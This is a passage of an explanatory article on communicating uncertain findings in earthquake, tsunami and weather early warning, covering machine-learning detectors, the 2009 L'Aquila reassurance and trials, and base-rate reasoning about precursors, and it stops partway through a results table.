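# Reporting uncertain AI findings in earthquake, tsunami and weather early warning

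## How does an unusual reading become a public warning?

An early warning system combines instruments, software, scientists and officials to alert people to a natural hazard in time for them to protect themselves. Many countries run such systems for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe weather. The instruments record around the clock and mostly pick up ordinary activity, such as traffic, tides, passing storms and, in active regions, small earthquakes. Occasionally, a reading or pattern differs from what the system normally records. This difference is called an anomaly, and it may come from a broken sensor, a harmless fluctuation or the first moments of a disaster.

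Software usually finds an unusual reading before a person does. Much of that software now uses machine learning, meaning engineers fitted its rules to large sets of past examples instead of writing them by hand. Someone still has to decide what to tell the public, often before anyone knows what the reading means. They may warn of an event that never comes, which is called a false alarm, or fail to warn of one that does, which is called a miss.

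### From the sensor to the public

Two earthquakes in California show, at a slow pace, how a reading becomes a public warning. On June 27, 1988, a magnitude 5.1 earthquake struck 60 miles south of San Francisco. The main concern was that it might be a foreshock, a smaller earthquake that comes before a larger one nearby. Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, told the state's Office of Emergency Services that a larger shock could follow within five days. The office issued a public advisory, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* printed on June 29. In August 1989 another earthquake hit the same area, and the two agencies followed the same steps. According to the USGS, the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake struck the region 69 days after the second advisory.

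An unusual reading passes from the sensor to the detection software, then to the scientist on duty, the civil authority and the public. So far, machine learning has been used mainly in the detection software. An older kind of detector compares the average shaking over the last few moments with the average over a longer period, and triggers when the ratio jumps. *Leveraging deep learning in global 24/7 real-time earthquake monitoring* (2020) proposed that the USGS's National Earthquake Information Center keep that trigger and pass its detections to neural networks for refinement. The center put a set of such models into operation in 2021. They refine the arrival time of each wave, classify the type of wave and roughly estimate how far away the earthquake was, according to Yeck (2022) in *Machine Learning Applications and Developments*. Human review remains part of the process. Patton (2024)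 described a later framework that produces the detections itself from the continuous stream of data.

In weather, machine learning is also used at a later stage, to produce the forecast. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, now runs AI models of the global atmosphere. These include an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points that forecasters use to estimate probabilities. Forecasters receive the output as guidance, according to NOAA's announcement, and people still issue the warnings.

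All of these are pattern detectors or forecasting models that take in numbers from instruments and output other numbers. Understanding AI's *How AI is shaking up the study of earthquakes* describes a widely used detector, Earthquake Transformer, which a Stanford team trained on 1.2 million hand-labeled stretches of seismic recording. For each moment in a new recording, it gives separate probabilities that an earthquake is under way, that a P wave (the first, faster wave) is arriving, and that an S wave (the second, slower wave) is arriving. Such detectors have about 350,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They typically find at least ten times as many earthquakes as earlier catalogs of the same area listed.

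A language model is trained on text, so it can draft or translate an alert, or answer a resident who asks whether to go back indoors. It therefore belongs at the end of the warning chain, between the authority and the public. Unlike a detector, which can mistake a passing truck for an earthquake, a language model can misstate how certain a report is, for example by dropping the word "possible" from a sentence about an earthquake.

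### How much time there is to check

Earthquake shaking leaves the least time for a warning. An earthquake's P waves do little harm and travel faster than the destructive waves that follow. Sensors near the epicenter detect the P waves, and an electronic alert can then reach people before the destructive waves do. According to Caltech, alerts in California typically arrive five to eight seconds after the earthquake begins, and people within about 10 miles of the epicenter will probably feel significant shaking first. People farther away may get a few seconds to a few tens of seconds of warning.

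No duty scientist could work inside that interval, and ShakeAlert, the system for the US West Coast, has none in its chain. The Southern California Seismic Network's *Overview of ShakeAlert EEW Algorithms and EEW Operations at Caltech* sets out the sequence as it stood in March 2025:

1. Three programs estimate the earthquake's size and, in two cases, its position. EPIC uses the height of the first P waves. FinDer matches the pattern of shaking across many stations to templates that seismologists prepared in advance. G-FAST uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, which helps with the largest earthquakes.
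2. Another program merges these estimates, and a further one calculates how strongly each place will shake.
3. A decision module publishes a message if the magnitude and location meet preset criteria.
4. Delivery partners, such as phone apps and the federal Wireless Emergency Alerts system, send the alert to the public.

These methods are automatic, but they rely on templates and on formulas from past earthquakes, and the overview mentions no machine learning. Researchers are trying it in supporting roles. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of EPIC with a learned filter against false triggers, which had run in real time since April 2023. According to the paper, the program needs as little as one second of data from one station and half a second from three more. *Detecting earthquakes in noisy real-time GNSS data with deep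 learning* (Dybing, Melgar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter for the satellite data that G-FAST uses.

On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert sent phones in the region an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The USGS (2026) found that bad readings from several stations had got past the automatic safeguards. The agency's chief scientist for ShakeAlert told Fox 5 DC that the system is "fully automated" (*USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*). People review its messages for earthquakes of estimated magnitude 4.0 or more only after the event, in ShakeAlert summaries.

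At the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, two people are on duty at all hours, one working and one on standby. According to McCreery and Kong (2022), in *Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC)*, they answer an alarm within a minute, review the software's calculations and judge the threat. The first message goes out in three to five minutes for a local earthquake and five to eight for a distant one. Seismic waves travel about 100 times faster than a tsunami, so this message is based on the earthquake's magnitude, location and depth. Instruments on the ocean floor and in harbors take from five minutes to two hours to detect a wave, depending on distance, according to NOAA's *Tsunami Warning Centers*. Staff then adjust or cancel the message. Before sending the first message, the duty scientist can therefore check whether the software has the earthquake roughly right, but often can't check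 whether there is a wave.

Weather warnings can come minutes or days ahead. The National Weather Service aims for an average of 13 minutes between a tornado warning and the tornado, though forecasters can sometimes give much more notice. In March 2025, forecasters in Missouri alerted first responders more than two hours before a strong tornado, with help from an experimental forecasting system described in *2025 In a Flash*, from NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL). For a hurricane or a heat wave, forecasters usually have days, so they can compare several models and wait for the next run.

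During a swarm, a cluster of small earthquakes without one clear main shock, scientists may have days or weeks to re-examine every recording and debate it with colleagues. That time lets them establish that the anomaly is real, but not what will follow, because nobody can reliably recognize a foreshock before the larger earthquake arrives. About 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one nearby within a week, according to the USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*.

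### Prediction, forecast and early warning

Weather services use "prediction" and "forecast" almost interchangeably, but seismologists use "prediction" only for a statement that gives an earthquake's definite time, place and magnitude. Much public confusion starts with this difference. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) gives a made-up example of a prediction, a magnitude 7.0 in San Francisco at 3 p.m. on July 15, 2050. Neither the USGS nor any other scientists have ever predicted a major earthquake.

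A forecast gives the probability of an earthquake in a region over a period, such as a 20% chance of a magnitude 6.0 or greater in Southern California within 30 years. Official agencies publish such forecasts, including short-term ones for aftershocks. An earthquake early warning is sent after an earthquake has begun but before the shaking reaches the recipient. A phone alert that arrives eight seconds before the shaking is therefore not a prediction of the earthquake.

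Deep learning detects earthquakes better than older methods do, but Mousavi and colleagues found that neural networks have so far forecast earthquake rates only marginally better than the standard statistical model. Better detection gives scientists many more small earthquakes to study, without a matching improvement in their ability to tell which ones matter.

### Counting hits and false alarms

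Any warning system's record fits into a two-by-two table. In an invented example, a weather office watches 1,000 storms and issues 80 warnings, and 40 of the storms produce a tornado.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 24 (hits) | 56 (false alarms) | 80 |
| **No warning** | 16 (misses) | 904 | 920 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that the office warned of: 24 out of 40, or 60%. Meteorologists also call it the probability of detection. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms: 56 out of 80, or 70%. The two figures have different denominators, so they need not add up to anything. (It is also easy to confuse the false alarm ratio with the share of harmless storms that drew a warning, which here is 56 out of 960, about 6%.)

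Suppose the office's software gives each storm a score, and the office warns above a certain threshold. If it lowers the threshold, every storm that got a warning before still gets one, and so do some others. Say the office now issues 150 warnings, with 30 hits and 120 false alarms. The hit rate rises to 75% and the false alarm ratio to 80%. The office has warned of six more tornadoes but has also issued 64 more false alarms. Only a better way of telling dangerous storms from harmless ones can improve both figures at once.

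US tornado warnings have moved in the opposite direction. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that the hit rate, false alarm ratio and lead time all fell in 2012, when forecasters appeared to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. A government-commissioned review by Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, could not determine the cause but reported the same explanation from the literature, that forecasters raised their threshold for warning after the tornadoes of spring 2011, then issued fewer warnings and missed more tornadoes. The official goals are a hit rate of at least 72% and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* gives a figure of about 2,900 tornado warnings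 a year, so the second goal allows some 2,000 false alarms annually.

The table also needs a time limit, which is awkward for earthquakes. If we score the California advisories strictly as five-day warnings, both were false alarms, and Loma Prieta was a miss.

### False reassurance

A miss leaves people without a warning. False reassurance is a statement, a number or a silence that leads people to think they are safe when they are not. It can be worse than a miss, because people may skip precautions they would otherwise have taken.

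The simplest form of false reassurance is an official telling residents that there is no danger when the evidence doesn't show whether there is. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, Italian prosecutors took scientists to court over this kind of reassurance.

A number can have the same effect if it is more precise than the knowledge behind it. Someone behind a five-meter sea wall who hears a forecast of "three meters" will probably stay, even if the wave could easily be twice that height. In Japan in March 2011, an early underestimate of the earthquake's magnitude led to some tsunami forecasts that were lower than the protective walls.

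Silence is the hardest form of reassurance to notice, since nobody issues it. A phone does not buzz, a seismometer shows nothing unusual, or an advisory expires. For earthquakes, this silence offers very little comfort. Small earthquakes and strange animal behavior led to an evacuation that saved many lives before the 1975 earthquake at Haicheng, China. The next large earthquake in China, at Tangshan in 1976, killed thousands and came without any such precursor (an anomaly that people claim is a sign of a particular coming disaster). According to the USGS, most earthquakes have no precursors, and activity like the small earthquakes before Haicheng rarely leads to a large one.

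An early report can be wrong in either direction, but waiting for clear evidence uses up the time in which people could act. Seismic waves travel a few miles every second, so with each extra second spent collecting data for an earthquake alert, the shaking reaches more people before the warning does. A tsunami center that waited for a reading from a distant ocean sensor could lose an hour or more, while the nearest coast may flood within minutes. During an earthquake swarm, no one can be certain whether a large earthquake will follow until it strikes or weeks pass without one. Whoever has the finding must therefore act on a probability, and how high it needs to be depends on how much expense and disruption the protective action would cause and how much loss it would prevent.

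## What went wrong at L'Aquila in 2009?

In early 2009, Italian officials had to act on such a probability in L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy. A swarm of tremors had been shaking the city for months. Seismometers recorded them and residents felt them. The failure was in what people in authority told the public, not in detecting the tremors. No automatic alert or machine learning was involved.

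### The swarm and the radon predictions

Accounts date the start of the swarm from October 2008 to January 2009, but all describe it growing. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a legal analysis of the case, reports about 50 tremors in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Authorities evacuated schools, and cracks appeared in many buildings.

Meanwhile Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the nearby Gran Sasso physics laboratory, was predicting earthquakes. He measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, with detectors he had designed himself, and he treated changes in it as a precursor. From February the media reported his predictions widely, and some people left their towns. According to Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, at least two of the predictions were false alarms, and there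 is no hard evidence that Giuliani gave anyone a valid prediction of the main earthquake. (Thomas Jordan, a seismologist at the University of Southern California, chaired the international commission that Italy set up after the disaster.)

Government scientists answered Giuliani in February. They said that there was no validated way to predict earthquakes, that swarms were common in that part of Italy and that the probability of a larger earthquake remained small. This was all correct, but people stayed worried. On the morning of March 30, the region's civil protection office went further and announced that it foresaw no more tremors. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the strongest yet, shook the city.

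### A "media operation"

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, read the regional announcement and phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councilor responsible for civil protection. A wiretap recorded the call, which Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) translate at length in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*. Bertolaso first told Stati that her staff must never write that there will be no more earthquakes. He then said he was sending the country's best earthquake experts to L'Aquila the next day to calm people down. He called this "more of a media operation," in the translation that Jordan quotes.

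Bertolaso also told Stati that the experts would say a hundred magnitude 4 tremors are better than silence because they release energy, so the damaging earthquake will never come. Earlier in the same phone call, he had scolded the region for ruling out further earthquakes, yet he planned to have scientists rule out a large one.

The experts came from the Major Risks Commission, which advises the department. In a press release, the department promised that the meeting would give the people of Abruzzo all the information scientists had about the tremors. In its letter to the experts, it mentioned only a careful examination of the swarm, not speaking to the public. This difference became important in court.

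### The meeting of March 31

A few minutes before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave an interview outside the building to the local station TV Uno. The trial judgment, Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), contains a full transcript. The reporter began by saying he was not asking for the miracle of being reassured. De Bernardinis answered that the tremors were normal for the area. He left the assessment to the scientists because his role there was operational, and asked people to stay alert without becoming anxious. He then said there was no danger and that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favorable, because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. When the reporter proposed a glass of local wine in the meantime, De Bernardinis recommended a Montepulciano.

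The meeting lasted about an hour. Enzo Boschi, then president of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), said an earthquake like the great one of 1703 was improbable in the short term but would not rule it out completely, according to minutes quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, il verbale della commissione*. Claudio Eva, a geophysicist at the University of Genoa, said nobody could promise that a seismic area would have no earthquakes. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a precursor of a strong one. He added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defense was to strengthen buildings and plan better.

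These minutes are weaker evidence than a recording. Participants signed them on April 6, hours after the earthquake, and Boschi later called them irrelevant for that reason. Two witnesses remembered a more reassuring discussion than the minutes record. Stati testified that one of the experts, she could not recall which, had said that the small tremors were discharging energy, and that no one objected. Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist from the neighboring region of Molise, testified that the experts expected nothing much stronger than magnitude 4. He told his superior by phone that he disagreed. A week earlier, he said, the strongest tremor had been a 2.8, and the same reasoning would have made 2.8 the limit, but a magnitude 4 followed. He asked how anyone could know that the next week would not bring a 5.

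Stati closed the meeting by thanking the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public. Afterward Barberi told a television reporter that most swarms die out, but that no one could rule out a stronger shock on that basis. De Bernardinis did not correct the interview he had given before the meeting, which local and national media broadcast. According to Crispi, De Bernardinis also said at the press conference that he expected no tremors stronger than those so far.

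### The night of April 5

By family custom, people in L'Aquila went outdoors after a strong tremor in case a stronger one followed. Shortly before 11 p.m. on April 5, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, discussed with his wife and their terrified nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the rest of the night outside. He remembered authoritative statements that each shock made a large earthquake less likely and persuaded them to stay inside.

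Another tremor came at 12:39 a.m. Prosecutors later argued that these two shocks made the official message more believable, since neither was stronger than the one on March 30. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck. Vittorini's building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people. Across the area, the earthquake killed 309 people, injured more than 1,500 and destroyed the homes of tens of thousands.

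### Why the energy claim was wrong

The commission concluded that small tremors could not be "considered a sure predictor of a strong event," in Jordan's translation. This meant that the swarm did not prove a large earthquake was coming. De Bernardinis told the public that "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy," which meant that the swarm made a large earthquake less likely. A worried listener could easily have taken the two statements for the same message, since both seem reassuring.

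Small earthquakes release too little energy to let off much of the pressure behind a large one. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases roughly 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4.0. Even Bertolaso's hundred magnitude 4 tremors would together release only about as much as a single magnitude 5.3, and by the day of the meeting L'Aquila had felt only one magnitude 4 tremor.

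The claim also gets the direction of the effect wrong. When a fault slips, it changes the forces on the surrounding rock and can push other faults closer to slipping. Earthquakes therefore cluster, and another earthquake, including a larger one, is more likely than usual for a while after each tremor. The commission's sentence was correct, but Jordan notes that few seismologists would call it complete, because it left out this increase in probability.

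### The anti-alarm

A week before the disaster, scientists could have known two things, on Jordan's account. A large earthquake was unlikely: if officials had raised an alarm, the probability of a false alarm would have been more than 100 times the probability of a miss if they had raised none. The swarm had also made a large earthquake much likelier than usual, perhaps by as much as a factor of 100. (The next section explains how both can be true.)

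Officials passed on only the first of these, and in too strong a form. Jordan thinks Giuliani distracted them. Giuliani had been predicting an earthquake, so they let themselves be drawn into the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake would hit. They had no way to answer it, but they wanted to calm people, and many residents took their reassurances as a no. Jordan calls the result an "anti-alarm," a categorical statement that a large earthquake will not occur.

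*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the international commission's report, uses "prediction" for any definite statement that an earthquake will occur or that one will not (an anti-alarm). Officials had correctly told the public that nobody can predict earthquakes, but they then made a prediction themselves by saying that one would not happen.

They could have said that the danger was higher than usual, though still low, and advised people on simple precautions. Many residents wanted only this. One of them, quoted in The Conversation's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain*, accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake and that evacuation was not an option, but wanted "clearer information on risks in order to make our choices."

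### The charges and the 2012 convictions

In June 2010 prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. The experts were Barberi, Boschi, Eva, the seismologist Giulio Selvaggi and the engineers Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce. Scientific societies around the world protested that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

Prosecutors alleged that the seven defendants had assessed the risk in an approximate, generic and ineffective way, and given the authorities and the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. They alleged that this alone had led people to stay indoors, and named 37 who died and five who were injured.

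On October 22, 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but held that the experts could have assessed the risk and had done so superficially. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that he considered them guiltier because they had taken part, consciously and uncritically, in Bertolaso's media operation.

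### How the courts connected words to deaths

To convict anyone, a court had to find that a statement had led a particular person to stay indoors and that this person died as a result. The defense argued that the victims had chosen freely, so the statements did not cause their deaths. All the courts rejected this argument but disagreed on how to prove the connection.

Billi relied on a theory from an anthropologist called by the prosecution, which held that institutions' statements shape how a community understands a situation and therefore how its members behave. He treated the theory as a scientific law. The appeals court refused to, because nobody had tested it properly or established how often it was wrong. The court started instead from ordinary experience, which suggests that people give weight to public statements from authorities backed by science. The judges then examined the evidence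 about each victim, asking whether the person had always gone outside after tremors, whether De Bernardinis's words had reached them and whether they had changed their habit because of them.

On November 10, 2014, the appeals court cleared the six experts. It found their opinions scientifically correct and held that their job was to advise the department, which was responsible for informing the public. It also found nothing recklessly reassuring in Barberi's television interview, which no witness had named as a reason for staying home.

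The judges upheld part of De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years. They found him negligent for giving a scientific opinion without being an expert or waiting for the meeting, and imprudent for reassuring people without grounds. They said he should have listened to the experts before issuing a statement that reported their view. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the court acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others.

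Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the acquittals on November 20, 2015, INGV announced. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). A judge acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial on September 30, 2016, according to the news agency AGI (2016).

### The dispute over the verdicts

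Imperiale and Vanclay think the experts were treated too leniently. The commission discussed how likely a large earthquake was but ignored the weakness of many of the city's buildings, which experts had known about for at least 20 years. The appeals judges considered this weakness irrelevant to the purpose of the meeting. Imperiale and Vanclay reply that the experts escaped conviction only because Italian regulations don't define what a risk assessment must contain. They call the meeting a political stunt, and report that Barberi and Dolce each phoned Bertolaso that evening to tell him it "went as instructed."

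The wiretap leaves little doubt about what Bertolaso wanted from the meeting, but it is much weaker evidence about the scientists. The appeals court found no proof that they knew of any plan to use the meeting to make a public statement. The two phone calls are the best evidence against that finding, but we can't tell from "as instructed" what the instructions were.

Jordan, however, saw no merit in prosecuting public servants who had acted in good faith under chaotic conditions. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh and a member of Jordan's commission, told Scientific American that fear of prosecution would discourage scientists from giving honest opinions. Selvaggi told the appeals court that on March 31 the experts had shown a map with L'Aquila in purple, the color for the highest hazard, and that he would say the same again.

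Even the conviction of De Bernardinis has critics. Crispi argues that the court showed only that he could have foreseen people feeling reassured. For manslaughter, it also had to show that he could have foreseen their deaths, and the same judges accepted that nobody could foresee the earthquake. In effect, they treated an event as foreseeable because he could not rule it out. In the round table *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), Domenico Notaro doubts that criminal law can deal with this kind of failure at all, because the failure grew out of poor organization among many people with connected tasks.

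These are serious objections to a prison sentence, but the statement was false whether or not making it was a crime.

### Later civil rulings

In October 2022 a civil court ruled that some of the 24 people who died in a collapsed apartment building were partly to blame. It assigned 40% of the blame to the builder and 15% to each of two government ministries, according to ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims* (2022). It assigned the remaining 30% to those victims because the judge considered it imprudent of them to have stayed indoors, as L'Unione Sarda's *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence* reported.

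A second case, reported in July 2024, concerned seven students who died. A court in L'Aquila upheld an earlier decision that the prime minister's office was not to blame and ordered the families to pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs, according to ANSA (2024). The judges found that the students had stayed inside by their own incautious choice, not because officials had reassured them. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) quotes the judges as finding no confirmation that the experts, other than De Bernardinis, had set out to calm the public.

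The criminal and civil judgments can both be valid, because each court considered the evidence about particular people. They are still uncomfortable together, because a senior official told the whole city that there was no danger, and years later judges faulted some of the dead for staying in their homes.

### What the international commission recommended

A few weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government appointed ten scientists from nine countries, with Jordan as chair, to report on short-term earthquake forecasting. They presented their findings in L'Aquila on October 2, 2009. They reviewed proposed precursors, from radon to animal behavior, and found that none had yet produced a successful way of predicting earthquakes. They recommended operational earthquake forecasting instead, which is the regular official publication of short-term earthquake probabilities.

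For Jordan, one of the main lessons was to separate scientific advice from the decision to act. An adviser who has to answer "danger" or "no danger" is deciding how much risk people should accept, which depends on matters outside seismology, such as the cost of closing schools or evacuating a city. Giving a probability instead leaves that judgment to the civil authority, which can weigh the costs and be held accountable for the decision. The commission therefore wanted scientists to express short-term changes in hazard as probabilities.

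Several of its other recommendations address particular mistakes made at L'Aquila:

- Agencies should publish probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as during a swarm, so that the public does not meet a new kind of information in the middle of a crisis.
- They should set in advance the probability at which each level of alert begins, based on costs and benefits.
- They should keep testing their forecasting models against long-term forecasts and rival models as new earthquakes occur.
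- They should follow what social scientists have learned about communicating with the public, for instance by keeping messages consistent.

The commission acknowledged that even in very active regions, the probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1% per day. None of the six countries it surveyed had systematically studied which precautions make sense at such low probabilities, and none had a complete national forecasting system. Jordan admitted that the California council he sat on did not meet the commission's standards.

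A strict separation of roles would have kept De Bernardinis from speaking for the scientists, but it could also give scientists a reason to keep quiet when an official misrepresents them. None of the experts publicly corrected his claim, and the appeals court cleared them partly because informing the public was not their job. Lucy Jones of the USGS thought the appeal verdict appropriate, but she told Physics World that seismologists should not feel vindicated, because they must take responsibility for how others communicate their information. Her view is compatible with separate roles, since officials can decide what to do while scientists speak up when someone misstates their findings.

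### What carries over to an automated monitor

A better detector would have made little difference at L'Aquila. The learned detectors described earlier might have found many more small tremors, but De Bernardinis could have explained those away as a discharge of energy too.

The anti-alarm, however, is easy to build into software. Suppose a model puts the chance of a large earthquake this week at 0.5%, up from the usual 0.005%, and its operators have set the alert threshold at 5%. A public page that shows only whether the threshold has been crossed will stay green, and visitors will probably read green as "no danger," although the risk has risen a hundredfold. The operators can avoid this by publishing the current probability next to the usual one. They also need a fast way to correct officials or journalists who cite the system for something it never calculated, as De Bernardinis cited the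 scientific community.

The experts signed their minutes after the earthquake, and the courts had to reconstruct the discussion from witnesses. A software monitor has an advantage here because it can store every output with a timestamp, so a later inquiry can check what the system had calculated and when.

Other parts of the case apply less well to AI warnings. Bertolaso wanted a calm public, a motive that a model lacks, although the people who choose its threshold may share it. The courts relied on residents' trust in a senior official backed by science, and the trial evidence doesn't show whether people would trust a reassuring app as much. De Bernardinis needed to wait only an hour to hear what the experts thought, but an automatic earthquake alert has to go out within seconds, so its operators must settle the wording and the threshold in advance.

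## How much does an anomaly tell us about a coming earthquake?

In the last days of March 2009, a large earthquake at L'Aquila was perhaps a hundred times more likely than usual, but still unlikely. The base rate is the chance of the dangerous event in a given place and period, without taking any anomaly into account. The probability gain is the factor by which an anomaly raises that chance. If the base rate is tiny, the probability stays small even after a very large gain.

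### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with new evidence. Let E stand for a large earthquake next week and A for an anomaly this week. We can calculate the probability of getting both by starting from either one, and the two answers must agree:

P(A) × P(E given A) = P(E) × P(A given E)

The same holds for an anomaly followed by a week with no large earthquake:

P(A) × P(no E given A) = P(no E) × P(A given no E)

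Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(A) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

odds of E after the anomaly = odds of E before it × P(A given E) / P(A given no E)

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how often the anomaly appears before large earthquakes divided by how often it appears in ordinary weeks.

Suppose a large earthquake strikes a region once every 20,000 weeks on average, or about once every 380 years. A detector flags 90% of the weeks before such an earthquake and 1% of ordinary weeks, so the likelihood ratio is 90. The odds of an earthquake in the following week are 1 to 19,999 before a flag and 90 to 19,999 after one. The probability after a flag is therefore about 0.45%, which means about 222 of every 223 flags are false.

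Out of two million weeks, 100 come just before a large earthquake, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 1% of the other 1,999,900, which makes 19,999 false flags. Nearly all flags are false, despite the low error rate, because nearly all weeks are ordinary.

Even if the detector caught every large earthquake, the probability of one after a flag would rise only to 0.5%. For half of its flags to be right, it could falsely flag only about one in 22,000 ordinary weeks, or about one week in 430 years. Nobody could check such a low false-alarm rate directly because, as Mousavi and colleagues point out, even well-monitored regions have only a few decades of high-quality digital recordings.

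### What foreshocks add

The best-documented precursor is a moderate shock before a larger one. Grandori and Guagenti (2009), in *Prevedere i terremoti*, an article on the lessons of L'Aquila, gathered estimates of how often a larger shock follows a moderate one. In the Garfagnana, a seismic area in Tuscany, a violent earthquake follows about 2% of moderate shocks. Researchers found similar figures for two other Italian areas and Southern California. The chance of a violent earthquake in the Garfagnana in a random week is about 100 times smaller, or 1 in 5,000.

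In September 1920, a shock that everyone in the area felt came a day before a magnitude 6.4 earthquake there, and many people survived because they had spent the night outdoors. In January 1985, the authorities put the area on alert after a magnitude 4.2 shock, but no larger earthquake followed.

For L'Aquila, Grandori and Guagenti adopted the 2% figure as a first approximation. Thomas Jordan's odds of more than 100 to 1 against a large earthquake imply a probability below 1%, although he also allowed for a gain of up to a hundredfold. A different base rate is enough to produce this gap, because a hundredfold gain turns 1 in 5,000 into 2% and 1 in 20,000 into 0.5%. The estimates also depend on the magnitude, area and period they cover, so a percentage is of little use without all three. The USGS figure of 5%, for example, is higher than either because it covers any earthquake larger than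 the first, even a magnitude 3.1 after a 3.0.

In the three Italian areas, about half of the strong earthquakes had no foreshocks. A week without a moderate shock therefore lowers the risk of a strong earthquake only by about half, and that risk was already very low.

It may be impossible to tell foreshocks from other small earthquakes. Sapienza University of Rome's *What can small earthquakes tell us about major ones?* describes the idea, from a 2024 paper by Zaccagnino and colleagues, that each earthquake simply makes others more likely. On this view, a foreshock is an ordinary member of a swarm that happens to come before a larger one. As evidence, the university cites large earthquakes with no seismic anomaly beforehand and the decrease in activity before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake.

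Grandori and Guagenti did see a way to get higher probabilities by combining precursors. They imagined two weak precursors, each followed by a strong earthquake 2% of the time. If an alert required both, the probability of a strong earthquake after an alert would rise to 62.5%. Their result implies a base rate of about 1 in 4,000, so each precursor multiplies the odds by about 80, and the two together by more than 6,000. But requiring both also means missing more earthquakes. If each precursor is absent before half of strong earthquakes, the alert would miss three-quarters of them.

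The calculation works only if nothing links the two precursors except the strong earthquakes. Radon and small tremors probably don't meet this condition, since tremors can break rock and release the gas. Two AI models that use the same list of earthquakes don't meet it either, so the calculation greatly overstates how much evidence their agreement adds.

### Testing precursors against random alarms

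After L'Aquila and the 2012 earthquakes in Emilia-Romagna, in northern Italy, the Department of Civil Protection funded nine research groups to look for precursors. Three produced testable results by the May 31, 2013 deadline. Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues (2015) evaluated these results in *Purported precursors*.

The two methods that used measurements from wells were tested by comparing how often earthquakes followed their alarms with how often earthquakes followed random alarms. The random alarms matched the real ones in number, place and duration, but started at random times. If the random alarms do as well as the real ones, the anomalies carry no useful information about timing. This comparison needs no theory of when earthquakes happen, so an error in such a theory can't make a method look good.

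The first method used 17,783 radon measurements from a well in northeastern Italy. Its proponent had set the threshold for an anomaly at 496 units until 2009 and at about 149 from 2010, without explaining the change. Mulargia and colleagues inferred that the proponent had picked these values after the earthquakes to fit them. They replaced them with a single threshold of two standard deviations above the average. This still favored the method, because nobody could have known the average of the whole period in advance.

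The proponent had not specified how soon or how close to the well an earthquake had to be, so the evaluators tried 16 combinations of four durations and four distances. Alarms of 100 days within 30 kilometers did best, with a success rate of 73%. But those alarms covered 62% of the whole period, and random alarms did at least as well 8% of the time. With 16 independent attempts, luck alone would produce at least one result that good about 74% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁶). The combinations overlap, so the real figure is lower, but the 8% result is still no evidence of a precursor.

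Mulargia and colleagues also ran the test in reverse and found that radon anomalies matched earlier earthquakes slightly better than later ones. They attribute this to earthquakes crushing the local rock and releasing radon trapped in it. When earthquakes cluster, the radon released by one can then look like a precursor of the next.

The second method used temperature, water flow, carbon dioxide and other measurements from wells in Emilia-Romagna. After the evaluators merged overlapping alarms, earthquakes followed 20 of the 73 that remained. Random alarms did at least as well in 80% of simulations.

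The third was an artificial neural network from a private company, Semeion. It divided Italy into 2,054 cells and forecast the largest magnitude in each cell for the next day. The evaluators tested it on nine months of later earthquakes and counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.5 of the actual magnitude.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes predicted | Predictions that came true |
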